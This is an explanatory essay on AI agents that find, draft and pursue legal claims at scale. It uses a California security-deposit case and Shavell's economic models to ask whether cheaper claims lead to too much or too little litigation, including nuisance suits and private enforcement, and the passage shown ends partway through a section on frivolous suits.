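# AI agents that pursue legal claims at scale, and whose interests they serve

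## How a legal claim works and what AI changes

A legal claim is a demand that one person or firm makes on another under the law, usually for money, and can take to court if the other side refuses. Pressing a claim takes knowledge, time and often a lawyer. AI systems have made part of that work much cheaper since chatbots such as ChatGPT became common after 2022. An AI legal agent is an AI system that finds, drafts, files or negotiates legal claims for someone, with some degree of autonomy. Such agents could help many people recover money they are owed. They could also burden defendants and courts with claims that nobody would have brought when doing so cost more. Which effect is larger depends on how much a claim costs and who pays.

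### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles moves out, and after 21 days the landlord has neither returned the $900 deposit nor sent a list of deductions. A California landlord has 21 days to return the money or send an itemised list, with receipts if the deductions total more than $125, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. The landlord can charge for damage but not for ordinary wear.

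So far the tenant has a grievance, not yet a claim. Arbel's law review essay *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* uses an account from legal sociology of how one becomes the other. The tenant has to notice an injury ("naming"), hold a particular person responsible ("blaming") and see the matter as a right against that person ("claiming"). Many people drop out during these steps. Arbel's example is a housekeeper in Queens whom a family promised $600 a week and paid $300. People would say the family had "stiffed" her and might never mention "breach of contract". There are no fees at this stage, but a tenant who has never heard of the 21-day rule loses $900.

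The tenant next sends a demand letter, which takes an evening to write. The tenant can also pay a lawyer to write it. One California lawyer advertises a letter in Terms.Law's *California Small Claims Court Overview* for $575, nearly two-thirds of the deposit. The landlord spends time reading and answering the letter. The public spends almost nothing, and a dispute that ends here takes little time or money from anyone. The landlord also has a reason to settle, because a judge who finds that the landlord kept the deposit in bad faith can award the tenant twice the deposit on top of the deposit itself, for a total of $2,700 on a $900 deposit. Nolo's *California Landlord's Guide to Security Deposit Disputes in Small Claims Court* advises landlords who have missed the deadline to do what they can to put things right.

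If the letter fails, the tenant can go to small claims court, a simplified court that hears claims by individuals of up to $12,500. California Courts' *Small claims in California* explains that neither side can bring a lawyer to the hearing, though both can get advice beforehand. Los Angeles County's *Small Claims Court Fees* lists a filing fee of $30 for a claim of up to $1,500 and $50 for one of up to $5,000, so asking for the bad-faith damages costs the tenant another $20. Somebody then has to deliver the papers to the landlord in the proper form, which lawyers call service. The sheriff does this for $50, and any adult other than the claimant can do it for free. The court in Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, will mail the papers for $15, but its *Small Claims Packet* (2026) warns that this often fails because the defendant has to sign for them.

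The landlord now has to spend hours finding receipts and photographs, and a morning at court, whether or not the claim is any good. In larger cases, most of the money goes to this stage. Arbel cites a survey in which large companies reported outside legal fees of roughly $2 million for fighting one case to the end.

The hearing usually takes place a month or two after filing, and it is the first stage that uses much public money. Taxpayers fund the judge, the clerk and the room, and a $50 fee can hardly cover them. If the tenant loses, the claim ends there, because in small claims only the defendant, here the landlord, can appeal.

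A tenant who wins still has to collect the money, because the court does not do it. A hearing to question the landlord about assets costs $60, a writ ordering collection $40 and a levy on a bank account $50. A tenant who needs all of these, and who used the sheriff for service, will have paid $250 in fees in total. The judge may add these costs to what the landlord owes, but the tenant gets nothing for the evenings spent on the case.

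### Who pays the lawyers

Small claims courts mostly keep lawyers out. In other courts, lawyers' fees are often the largest cost of a claim, and countries differ on who pays them. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyer, win or lose, while under the English rule the loser also pays a large part of the winner's legal costs. But many American statutes, including civil rights laws, let a winning claimant recover fees from the defendant, and English courts mostly leave each side to pay its own lawyer in small claims.

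The difference matters most when a claim is bad. Suppose a former tenant with no real case sues for $3,000 in an ordinary civil court, and the landlord's lawyer would charge $4,000 to see it through. (Arbel puts the cost of a lawyer in common disputes at between $2,754 and $6,370.) Under the American rule, a landlord who fights and wins still pays the $4,000, so it is cheaper to settle for $2,000. A claim with little or no merit that pressures the defendant to settle in this way is called a nuisance suit. The English rule weakens the tactic, because a landlord who wins can recover most of the bill from the tenant if the tenant has money. But it also deters people with good but uncertain cases, who risk paying both sides' lawyers if they lose.

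A self-represented litigant, a party who goes to court without a lawyer ("pro se" in American courts), shifts the balance again. Such a claimant has no lawyer's bill and, under the American rule, little risk of having to pay the defendant's, while the defendant may still be paying by the hour. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* (Ebron, 2026), written for a company that helps self-represented litigants, puts them at nearly 80 per cent of people in American civil courts. This asymmetry is old, but the difficulty of writing legal papers without a lawyer kept it in check.

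### Cost as a filter

American lawyers charge $292 an hour on average, by Arbel's figures, so about three hours of a lawyer's time would use up the whole deposit. The tenant can realistically only pursue the claim alone or give up, and most people in this position give up. Arbel cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year, and another that low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92 per cent of theirs. Arbel also calls such estimates notoriously unreliable, and a legal problem is not the same thing as a valid claim. Still, the estimates would have to be very far off to undermine the basic point that most valid claims never reach a court because they cost more to bring than they yield.

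Cost therefore filters claims rather poorly, because the decision to sue depends on the stake and the expense and only partly on merit. Suppose that bringing a claim takes $400 worth of fees, time and bother. A tenant with a 90 per cent chance of recovering $300 has an expected recovery of $270, so he doesn't sue. A tenant with a 10 per cent chance of winning $6,000 has an expected recovery of $600, so he sues even though his claim is much weaker.

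The trouble and expense of going to court also keep out some bad claims. Arbel points to firms that buy unpaid consumer debts and sue to collect them, a trade with a reputation for abusive lawsuits. These burdens deter the firms from suing over debts below $500, and often below $1,000, which is probably the only reason many debtors haven't been sued.

If AI halves the cost of a claim to $200, it becomes worthwhile for the tenant to bring the sound $300 claim. It also becomes worthwhile for somebody to bring a claim with a 4 per cent chance of winning $6,000, which is worth $240 on average. Arbel expects more claims of both kinds and does not think anyone can predict the net effect with confidence.

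### Which steps AI makes cheaper

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies surges of AI-assisted requests to public bodies, including courts. It uses a standard division of the burden of dealing with the state, which also fits the deposit case well: learning costs (finding out about the 21-day rule), compliance costs (writing the letter, filling in the form, keeping track of deadlines) and psychological costs (the unpleasantness of fighting a former landlord). Current AI systems reduce all three to some extent.

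AI may help most at the earliest stage of a claim, since sociologists think that most potential claims end before anyone writes anything down. Arbel told ChatGPT that a landlord wanted payment for fixing mould in a basement, and it replied that such repairs are typically the landlord's job. A lawyer would find this obvious, but that one free reply identified the injury, the responsible party and the right.

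The most visible fall in price has been in drafting. Arbel reports a 2024 test in which reviewing a contract cost $74.26 with a junior lawyer and about 25 cents with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Defendants benefit from the same lower prices. TechRadar's *I did it all with the help of AI* describes a driver who used ChatGPT to win a three-year dispute over a parking ticket.

Other parts of bringing a claim have barely changed. Filing fees are the same, somebody still has to hand the papers to the landlord, and the tenant still has to attend the hearing and then collect any money awarded. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that judges decide at human speed, that licensing rules restrict who may give legal help, and that two opponents with better tools may create more work for each other.

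A chatbot that only writes may help the tenant with the $900 deposit less than it seems, because the claim requires little drafting and several other obstacles remain. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, describe a person with a legal problem as choosing between hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and dropping the matter. AI makes it easier to draft documents without a lawyer, so some people who would have hired one or dropped the matter go to court alone instead. But it saves little work when the documents are short. The claim form in a California small claims court is short, and Zhang and colleagues find no rise in filings there, whereas self-representation has risen sharply in federal suits that require a full written complaint.

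### Three kinds of AI legal agent

The number of obstacles that remain depends on how much of the job the system does, and people who argue about "AI lawsuits" often have quite different systems in mind.

The simplest AI tool is a drafting assistant. A tenant describes a problem to a chatbot, gets a letter and a completed form, and does everything else themselves.

A claim-running service would handle the whole small claim. It would write to the landlord, negotiate, choose the court, file online, book the sheriff, track deadlines and start collection, asking the tenant to approve the main steps. In California, the tenant would still have to attend the hearing.

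A claim-finding system starts work before it has a client. It might search tenants' reviews and public records for landlords who habitually keep deposits, then contact their former tenants and offer to recover the money for a share. Claims management companies, which Schmitz and colleagues describe, have long used this business model, submitting templated claims in bulk for things like delayed flights and taking a cut. AI would remove much of the labour that limits these companies. It would also avoid some existing restrictions on frequent filing. Contra Costa County charges $100 a case to anyone who files more than twelve in a year, and allows each claimant only two claims a year above $2,500. A system acting for 500 different tenants, each filing once, would trigger neither rule.

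In late 2026, AI drafting assistants are common, but AI that runs or finds claims is not. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 recent surges in demand for government services that officials or other credible sources blamed on AI. In 87 per cent of them, AI had made text easier to produce, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. They saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own on any scale, but their method would tend to miss this, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, while a short web form looks the same whoever filled it in. Companies already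 advertise AI for handling claims in bulk, so the safest reading is that AI does run and find claims on a small scale, but has not yet had a clear effect on the courts.

AI agents could quickly increase the number of legal violations that are pursued. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that enforcement has always been partial because people can detect and pursue only so many violations, and that AI agents could bring something close to "perfect enforcement". Kolt is thinking mainly of governments, but private claims are limited in the same way. An AI agent has no standing to sue in its own name, so for now a person or a firm must bring every claim.

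### Whose interests the agent serves

That person or firm is the principal, and the agent is the person or AI system that acts on the principal's behalf. Lawyers have been agents in this sense for centuries, and the usual worry is that they might neglect the client or pad the bill. Cheap AI agents raise a further worry about people other than the client.

Economists call an effect on someone who had no part in a decision an externality. When the tenant decides to sue, the landlord loses a morning, the judge loses an hour and everybody else in the queue waits longer, but the tenant does not have to take these losses into account. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a pending case in which an insurer is trying to make OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pay for such effects. The insurer says that a woman settled a disability claim in January 2024,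 and that a year later her own lawyer told her the release she had signed ruled out reopening it. It is suing over AI-assisted briefs in the dispute, which it says amount to practising law without a licence. Defence lawyers have begun advising companies to sort AI-assisted claims early to control costs, as in Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*.

Externalities can also be good. If the landlord loses $2,700 over a $900 deposit, the next tenant will probably get a cheque within 21 days, and so may the tenants of other landlords who hear about the case. None of them paid for the lawsuit. This is the deterrence benefit of a claim, the harm prevented because people who might cause it expect someone to sue. When deciding whether to sue, the tenant has no more reason to consider this benefit than to consider the hour of the judge's time.

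Researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, draw a distinction that applies to this gap. An AI system has principal-level (or direct) alignment if it does what its principal wants. It has society-level (or social) alignment if it also takes proper account of how its behaviour affects everyone else.

An agent that recovers the $900 quickly and cheaply, with the tenant's approval at every step, is aligned with its principal. Whether it is also aligned with society depends on how it affects the landlord, the court, the other people in the queue and future tenants, and on how many other agents are doing the same thing on the same day. Even if every agent serves its own client well, the combined effect may not be good for everyone.

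## Economic models of suing too much and too little

*The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1981) set out the standard economic model of litigation. A claimant's private incentive to sue is the expected gain from the claim minus the claimant's own costs. The socially optimal level of litigation minimises the total cost of harm, precautions and litigation. Shavell found no reason to expect the private incentive to produce that level. People may sue too much or too little, depending mostly on how easily the harm could have been prevented.

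### What claimants leave out

Claimants impose large costs on others when they sue. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) cites figures showing that claimants in American injury cases in 2000 paid about 52 per cent of the two sides' combined legal bills. They therefore ignored roughly half the cost of suing, and somewhat more once the courts' own costs are included, which encourages too many suits.

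Claimants also ignore the deterrence benefit of a suit, which is society's gain from it, since the award only moves money from the defendant to the claimant. People may sue too little when that benefit is much larger than the award, and they sue even more excessively than the costs alone would suggest when it is much smaller.

The 1981 paper has numerical examples of suing too much and suing too little. In the example of suing too much, an accident does $1,000 of damage, and a $50 precaution cuts its probability from 20 to 10 per cent. A suit costs each side $300. Victims will sue, because they can spend $300 to recover $1,000, and potential defendants will therefore take the precaution. The total cost per potential defendant is $210, made up of $50 for the precaution, $100 in expected damage and $60 in expected legal fees. If nobody could sue, nobody would take the precaution, and the cost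 would be $200 in expected damage. The suits therefore halve the expected number of accidents but raise the total cost to society by $10 per potential defendant.

Now suppose the damage is only $100, a $1 precaution cuts the probability of an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a suit costs each side $125. Victims won't pay $125 to recover $100, so they don't sue, injurers don't take the precaution, and the expected damage is $10. If victims did sue, the total expected cost would be $4.50: $1 for the precaution, $1 in damage and $2.50 in legal fees. The total is lower even though each suit costs $250 in fees over a $100 loss, because the threat of being sued prevents nine accidents out of ten and few suits are brought.

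### The private and social conditions

In 1999 Shavell, in *The Level of Litigation*, extended the model to let people choose how much to spend on care. The party who might cause an accident is the injurer, and the party who might suffer it is the victim, who becomes the claimant by suing. The symbols are:

- h, the harm that an accident does, which is also what a court awards the victim
- x, what the injurer spends on care
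- p(x), the probability of an accident at that level of care, so that p(0) is the probability with no care at all
- cV, cI and cP, the costs of a suit to the victim, the injurer and the public
- c, the total cost of a suit, which is cV + cI + cP

A victim sues if h > cV, that is, if the harm exceeds the victim's own cost. Suits are good for society if

p(0)h − [x + p(x)h] > p(x)c

The left side is the deterrence benefit, which is the expected harm without care minus both the cost of the care that suits induce and the expected harm that remains. The right side is the expected cost of litigation. It is c multiplied by p(x) because a suit happens only after an accident.

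The two conditions have very little in common. The victim's decision does not depend on the injurer's legal costs, the court's costs or whether care does any good. In the social condition, the victim's cost is only one part of c.

A suit costs the same in this model whatever the harm, so suits are worth their cost to society only when the harm is above some level, which Shavell calls h°. People bring too many suits if h° is above cV and too few if it is below.

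Every victim in the model has a good case and wins exactly what they lost, so any excess suits are valid claims. Screening out bad claims would not solve the problem of excess suits, which is separate from that of nuisance suits.

### Two kinds of accident

In Shavell's first 1999 example, the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.05/(1 + 0.004x), where x is the number of dollars spent on care. The probability is 5 per cent with no care and half that with $250 of care. A suit costs the victim $5,000, the injurer $8,000 and the public $3,000, for a total of $16,000. Victims sue whenever the harm exceeds $5,000, but suits are worth their cost to society only when the harm exceeds $22,888.

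Take a harm of $7,000. The victim sues and comes out $2,000 ahead. If nobody sued, the injurer would take no care, and the expected cost to society would be 5 per cent of $7,000, or $350. With suits, an injurer who has an accident loses $15,000 (the damages plus the injurer's own legal costs), and so spends $183.01 on care. This lowers the probability of an accident to 2.89 per cent. The expected cost to society is now $183.01 plus 2.89 per cent of $23,000, which Shavell gives as $847.71. (It is $846.96 without the rounding.)

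More than half of that, about $462, is the cost of litigation. The injurer also spends $183 on care that prevents only about $148 of expected harm. Injurers spend this much on care because they are also trying to avoid their own $8,000 legal bill.

In the other example, p(x) = 0.05/(1 + x). The probability of an accident without care is still 5 per cent and the legal costs are the same, but now $1 of care halves the risk. Suits are worth their cost to society when the harm exceeds $1,151, but victims still sue only when it exceeds $5,000. With a harm of $1,500, nobody sues and the expected cost to society is $75. If victims did sue, injurers would spend $28.58 on care and the expected cost to society would fall to $58.33, even though each suit would cost more than ten times the sum in dispute.

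Legal costs and victims' decisions are the same in both examples, which differ only in how well care works. We therefore can't tell from legal costs alone whether people are suing too much.

### What happens when AI makes claims cheaper

For any accident risk of the form p(x) = a/(1 + tx), the social threshold has a simple formula. Here a is the probability with no care and t measures how quickly care reduces it. An injurer who must pay h + c after an accident will spend on care until 1 + tx = √(at(h + c)). Care, accidents and litigation then cost (2√(at(h + c)) − 1)/t in total. Without suits, there is no care and the cost is ah. Setting these equal and solving for h gives

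h° = (1 + 2√(atc)) / (at)

Shavell wrote more than twenty years before ChatGPT, so the AI figures below are this reference's own calculations from his formula. In the first hypothetical case, an AI legal agent cuts only the claimant's cost, by 90 per cent, from $5,000 to $500. In the second, AI cuts everybody's costs by 90 per cent, including the court's.

| | Victims sue above | Worth suing above, if $250 of care halves the risk | Worth suing above, if $1 of care halves the risk |
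|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5,000 | $22,888 | $1,151 |
| Claimant's cost falls 90% | $500 | $20,166 | $979 |
| All three costs fall 90% | $500 | $10,657 | $378 |

The claimant's threshold equals the claimant's cost, so AI lowers it by 90 per cent. The social threshold depends on the total cost of a suit, which falls only from $16,000 to $11,500. The claimant's share of that total drops from 31 per cent to 4 per cent, which gives the claimant less reason to hesitate before suing.

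When harm is hard to prevent, AI makes an existing problem worse. Every suit it adds is over a harm between $500 and $5,000, and none is worth its cost. For a harm of $1,000, the expected cost to society rises from $50 without suits to about $551 with them, mostly because AI doesn't lower the costs of defendants and courts. The suits that victims were already bringing do become cheaper. The $7,000 case now costs society about $717 instead of $847, still about twice what it would cost if nobody sued.

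When harm is easy to prevent, AI takes victims from bringing too few suits to bringing slightly too many. Victims used to drop claims between $1,151 and $5,000 that were worth bringing. With AI they bring all of these, along with claims between $500 and $979 that aren't worth bringing. Even so, society may well be better off than before. With a harm of $3,000, the cost to society falls from $150 to about $53, while with a harm of $600 it rises from $30 to about $48. AI would leave society worse off in this case only if small harms were far more common than large ones.

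The results depend heavily on whether defendants and courts get the same savings as claimants. If all three costs fall by 90 per cent, the gap for hard-to-prevent harm shrinks by about half, and for easy-to-prevent harm there are slightly too few suits again. For any of them, 90 per cent is probably too high an estimate, since hearings still take everyone's time.

Cheaper claims can also make previously wasteful suits worthwhile. In the 1981 example with $1,000 of damage, victims were already suing, so AI adds no suits. If AI cuts their legal expenses from $300 to $30, the total cost falls from $210 to $183, which is less than the $200 cost of having no suits.

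The social thresholds in the table are based on Shavell's assumption that a sued injurer pays for the harm plus the whole cost of the suit, with a tax covering the victim's and the public's share of that cost. Under the American rule, the injurer usually pays only the damages and their own lawyer. Redoing the calculation on that basis moves the social thresholds to about $23,173 and $1,211 before AI, and to about $20,237 and $993 after the claimant's cost falls, but doesn't change the conclusions.

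### Settlement

More than 90 per cent of cases settle, which saves the cost of a trial. Shavell's 1999 article splits the $16,000 into $7,000 spent before trial and $9,000 at trial. If both sides know how large the harm was, they always settle, and suing becomes worthwhile for society above $16,832 instead of $22,888. Victims still sue above $5,000, because the defendant knows they could go to trial and makes an offer on that basis. If AI then cuts the victim's costs by 90 per cent at both stages, the same formula makes suing worthwhile for society above about $15,198 and for the victim above $500. Settlement narrows the gap between the two thresholds but still leaves it very large.

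The possibility of settlement can also attract claimants. Miceli (2008), in *The Social versus Private Incentive to Sue*, gives an example in which victims lose anything up to $1,000, filing costs $50 and a trial costs each side $300. If every case goes to trial, 65 per cent of victims sue, and the suits cost more than they save by preventing accidents. If the parties can settle, a defendant who can't observe the victim's loss offers everyone $300, and every victim files. But the suits now save more than they cost, because 60 per cent of victims accept the offer and avoid a trial. A rise in the number of claims is therefore weak evidence that society is worse off, at least if most claims end early and cheaply.

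Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that the same two omissions also distort the choice between settlement and trial, and how much each side spends. For example, a manufacturer may pay a claimant well to settle before a trial reveals a dangerous defect. This suits both of them, but other customers would have benefited from the trial.

### When the defendant can control the harm

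In Shavell's model, care changes the probability of an accident. That suits car crashes, but in many disputes the harm is certain and the defendant can choose its size, as with a half-finished job or noise from a workshop. Menell (1983), in *A Note on Private versus Social Incentives to Sue*, adapted the model to these cases, and Miceli's survey explains the result.

A defendant in this position can avoid a suit by keeping the harm just below what it would cost the victim to sue. Suppose suing costs a neighbour $400. The workshop can reduce its noise until it does just under $400 of harm, which the neighbour will put up with, or it can make more noise, get sued and pay damages. The neighbour loses about $400 either way, through the noise or through legal costs, so the option that is cheaper for the workshop is also cheaper for society. Menell therefore found that defendants make the right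 choice between preventing a suit and facing one.

Cheaper claims therefore seem good. If AI cuts the neighbour's cost of suing to $40, the workshop can do only $40 of harm before suing becomes worthwhile, so it may become quieter without anyone filing a claim. Court statistics would not show this benefit.

But Louis Kaplow (1986) and then *The Divergence between Social and Private Incentives to Sue* (Rose-Ackerman and Geistfeld, 1987) showed that a ban on suits can still be better. Miceli sets out the condition, and an invented example shows why it can hold. Suppose the noise does $500 of harm, soundproofing costs $600 and cuts the harm to $40, and defending a suit costs the workshop $300. When suing costs $600, the neighbour doesn't sue, and the total cost is the $500 of harm. If AI cuts the cost of suing to $50, the workshop would face $500 in damages and $300 in legal fees, so it pays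 $600 for soundproofing instead. The neighbour still doesn't sue, because the remaining harm is less than the cost of suing. The total cost is now $640, which leaves society $140 worse off.

Menell was right about the defendant's choice once suits are allowed, but his critics were right that this doesn't settle whether to allow them. The disagreement matters for measuring the effects of AI legal agents, because the largest effects may be on people who change their behaviour to avoid being sued, and only some of those changes will be worth making.

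### Negligence and contracts

The models described so far assume strict liability, under which injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. If this rule worked perfectly, a credible threat of being sued would be enough to make people take the required care. Victims would then have nobody to sue, and there would be no legal costs. Shavell concludes that the state should always subsidise suits in this case, since it would never have to pay for one. By the same logic, an AI legal agent that enabled every victim to sue would be purely beneficial.

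Real courts make mistakes, and victims often can't tell whether the injurer was careless until they have sued. So victims would also sue some careful people, and some of those defendants would lose. Shavell still thinks excessive litigation is likely to be a smaller problem under negligence than under strict liability, because a victim has to prove more to win. Whether this remains true may depend on how well AI agents can tell careless defendants from careful ones before they file.

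Contract disputes are different because the parties meet before anything goes wrong. Two firms that sign a contract both want to keep down their joint losses and legal costs, so they can agree that certain problems don't count as a breach, or send disputes to cheap arbitration. Shavell therefore expects the private and social incentives to sue to be roughly in line, except that neither party cares about the cost to the courts. He adds that many contracts aren't detailed enough to include such terms.

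Making claims cheaper to bring could disrupt older contracts, even those the parties negotiated sensibly. A firm that offered generous refund terms when one customer in fifty used them may find that AI agents claim refunds for every customer. It can change its terms for new customers, and perhaps raise its prices, but it has to honour the old terms for existing customers.

### Compensation and precedent

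Shavell gives little weight to compensation, which most people would say is the point of suing, because the legal system is an expensive way to provide it. Delivering a dollar to a victim costs about another dollar in litigation and related expenses. Insurance can compensate victims for much less.

This argument is good for car crashes but weak for most of the small claims that AI makes affordable, because people don't usually have insurance against a landlord who keeps a deposit or an employer who pays half the agreed wage. Shavell's 2003 chapter counts compensation as a social benefit where insurance is unavailable, which brings the private and social benefits of these claims closer together.

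However, the model was built for harm that destroys something, such as a car crash. A landlord who wrongly keeps a tenant's $900 only transfers money. Shavell counts only costs, so on his approach the harm is much less than $900 and includes things such as the tenant's hardship and the care that future tenants take to avoid being cheated. Someone who thinks that enforcing rights matters in itself will want more small claims than is optimal under the model.

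Precedent is another benefit that claimants mostly ignore. A trial can clarify the law for thousands of people who weren't involved, or replace a bad rule. Miceli describes a theory in which courts replace bad rules without judges trying to, because bad rules impose larger losses, so people litigate them more often and courts get more chances to overturn them. In his own version, the law improves as long as the share of judges biased against the better rule is smaller than the share of trials that involve a bad rule. Settlements contribute nothing to this process, so AI agents will add little precedent if most of their many claims settle quickly.

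### Private enforcement and large penalties

In Shavell's model, each victim has one loss to recover. A claim-finding system that takes a share of the proceeds is closer to a private police force, the subject of an older economic literature. In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner asked what would happen if private firms caught offenders and kept the fines.

Economists of public enforcement had already noticed that raising fines costs a government much less than catching more offenders. A 10 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average, but the larger fine needs far fewer investigations. A government can therefore raise the fine and investigate less. Landes and Posner pointed out that private enforcers investigate more when the fine rises, because each offender is worth more to them,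 and enforcement becomes excessive.

The same thing could happen with laws that award more than the victim lost. Shavell mentions that legislatures have sometimes multiplied damages to encourage suits. In California, for example, a landlord who keeps a $900 deposit in bad faith can owe $2,700. If one wronged tenant in three sues and wins that much, the landlord pays an average of $900 for each deposit kept, which is the amount taken. If AI agents find and represent all three, the average is $2,700. That gives honest landlords a strong reason to return money they could rightly keep, though it may be fine for landlords who are plainly cheating.

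The right penalty depends on how many people claim. Penalties set high to make up for rare enforcement would become too large if enforcement became common, and legislatures could lower them. This seems a more practical response to AI agents than trying to keep claims expensive, though it only works if judges and legislators notice the change soon enough.

### Fees and subsidies for suing

In principle, the state can correct the number of suits by changing the cost of suing. If people sue too much, it charges a fee equal to h° − cV, the gap between the social and private thresholds. If they sue too little, it pays a subsidy equal to cV − h°. In Shavell's examples, the fee is $17,888 where harm is hard to prevent, and the subsidy is $3,849 where it is easy to prevent.

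After AI cuts the claimant's cost by 90 per cent, the fee for hard-to-prevent harm rises to about $19,666. For easy-to-prevent harm, the subsidy of $3,849 becomes a fee of about $479. A government that kept the subsidy that was right before AI would be paying people to bring claims it should mildly discourage.

A fee on claimants doesn't make injurers careful enough, because injurers still ignore the victim's and the public's legal costs. Shavell therefore adds a tax of $8,000 on injurers who are sued, which would fall to $3,500 with AI. The money goes to the state because a larger award would attract more suits. If the state can only adjust damages, raising them makes injurers more careful but also attracts more suits. *The Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation in the Theory of Liability* (1986) shows that the best award may then be higher or lower than the harm.

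*Optimal Design of Private Litigation* (Kaplow, 2017) also accounts for court errors and for harmless acts that people may avoid for fear of a suit, such as a landlord's justified charge for a broken door. In its model, the state can charge or subsidize either side, change what losing claimants pay and adjust how much evidence a claimant needs. With no limits on these tools, the state can get as close as it likes to the ideal result. Real governments are limited, most seriously by what they know.

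Making claimants pay the full cost of their suits would take little knowledge to apply, but it can lead to the wrong suits because a claimant's benefit from suing differs from society's. Shavell contrasts this with charging a farmer for a visit from a government vet. The farmer gets the whole benefit of the visit, so a farmer who is willing to pay its full cost should have it. Full-cost pricing gives the wrong result in both of the 1981 examples. The victim with a $1,000 loss would pay the $600 and bring a wasteful suit, and the victim with a $100 loss would drop a useful suit rather than pay $250.

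The English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' legal costs, isn't a general solution either. In Shavell's model every claimant has a good case, so the rule would make suing free for them and encourage more suits. We can't judge from the rule's effect on weak claims whether there are too many good ones.

### Why the answer depends on deterrence

To choose between a fee and a subsidy, the state has to know how much harm the threat of a suit prevents and what the precautions cost. Shavell doubts that judges could work this out case by case, but thinks legislatures could make reasonable guesses for whole categories of suits. Some legislatures have already set policy for whole categories, though not necessarily for his reasons. New Zealand has barred suits over personal injuries, for example, and legal aid programmes elsewhere pay for people to sue.

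Shavell guesses that Americans sue too much over car accidents and defective products. Drivers already have good reasons not to crash, including their own safety and the criminal law, and insurance pays most of the damages when they do. Firms lose customers if their products hurt people. In the model, injurers take no care unless somebody might sue them, so it exaggerates the deterrence benefit in cases like these. The evidence Shavell had in 2003 was limited. Studies of car accidents contradicted each other, and one of the few studies on products found no link between the amount of litigation and rates of injury or death.

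He expects too few suits when a firm harms many people slightly and could cheaply stop. His example is a factory whose smoke makes the paint peel on nearby houses. No homeowner would sue over the paint, so the factory never installs an inexpensive filter. An AI legal agent could make that claim worth bringing, and a handful of suits might get the factory to install the filter. The same agent could help drivers bring thousands more claims over minor collisions, which would cost insurers and courts a great deal and probably make very few people drive better.

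## Models of how defendants, rivals and courts respond

In Shavell's basic model, every claimant has a good case and a suit costs each side a fixed amount. In practice, some people bring weak claims because defendants will pay to get rid of them, each side's spending depends on what the other side spends, and courts slow down as they get busier. These differences affect whether society benefits when claims cost less to bring.

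### Paying to end a weak claim

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains how someone can profit from a claim both sides know is bad. In its example, filing the claim costs $25. If the defendant ignores it, the court awards the claimant $1,000 by default. Responding costs the defendant $200, after which the claimant can drop the claim or spend $100 on a trial with a 1 per cent chance of winning the $1,000.

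A trial is worth only $10 on average to the claimant, who will therefore drop the claim if the defendant responds. The defendant knows this, but responding costs $200. If the claimant demands $180, the defendant can pay it, spend $200 on a defence or lose $1,000 by default. Paying is cheapest, and the claimant makes $155 after the $25 cost of filing.

A claimant who would never go to trial can therefore demand as much as it costs the defendant to respond, or the sum claimed if that is smaller. Filing makes sense whenever it costs less than this, regardless of the claim's strength. Rosenberg and Shavell also consider someone with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 at a trial that would cost them $250. Their expected award is only $210, so they wouldn't go to trial either, but they can still get a $200 settlement. The tactic therefore also helps people with good claims that are too small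 to take to trial.

A claimant who would go to trial can demand a larger settlement, equal to the defendant's cost of responding plus the average award, but no more than the sum claimed. The table applies these rules to both claims and shows the largest settlement the claimant could get if AI cuts the cost of a trial or a defence by 95 per cent and filing still costs $25.

| | Weak claim (1% chance of $1,000) | Sound claim (70% chance of $300) |
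|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200 | $200 |
| Claimant's trial cost falls 95% | $210 | $300 |
| Defendant's cost falls 95% | $10 (not worth filing) | $10 (not worth filing) |
| Both fall 95% | $20 (not worth filing) | $220 |

If only claimants have AI, the person with the sound claim gains the most, because they can now afford a trial. If only defendants have it, neither claim is worth bringing. If both have it, the sound claim settles for about what it is worth and nobody brings the weak one. That good result depends on the $25 cost of filing. If filing were free, someone would bring the weak claim to gain $20.

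Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, uses a version of this model to argue that AI could lead to more nuisance suits if the cost of filing falls by more dollars than the cost of defending, or fewer if the reverse happens. If the $25 and the $200 both fell by 90 per cent, the gap between them would shrink from $175 to $17.50. Few people would bring a bad lawsuit for $17.50, but a claim-finding system that could file 10,000 of them might.

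AI may well make filing claims cheaper before it makes defending against them cheaper. Rosenberg and Shavell point out that courts reject only plainly frivolous claims at the start, and a skilled drafter can write a complaint that survives this check. The defendant then has to gather evidence, which is expensive. AI gives everyone some of that drafting skill, but somebody still has to find the receipts and talk to the witnesses.

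### How defendants can fight back

*Modeling Frivolous Suits* (Bone, 1997) argues that this kind of nuisance suit can't be a very serious problem. A defendant who knows that a claim is bad only has to file a simple denial, so settlements should be small. The two sides will also bargain. If filing costs $500, a denial costs $1,000 and they settle for half the cost of the denial, the claimant gets $500, which only covers the filing. This argument gets weaker as filing gets cheaper. If AI cut the cost of filing to $50, the claimant would make $450.

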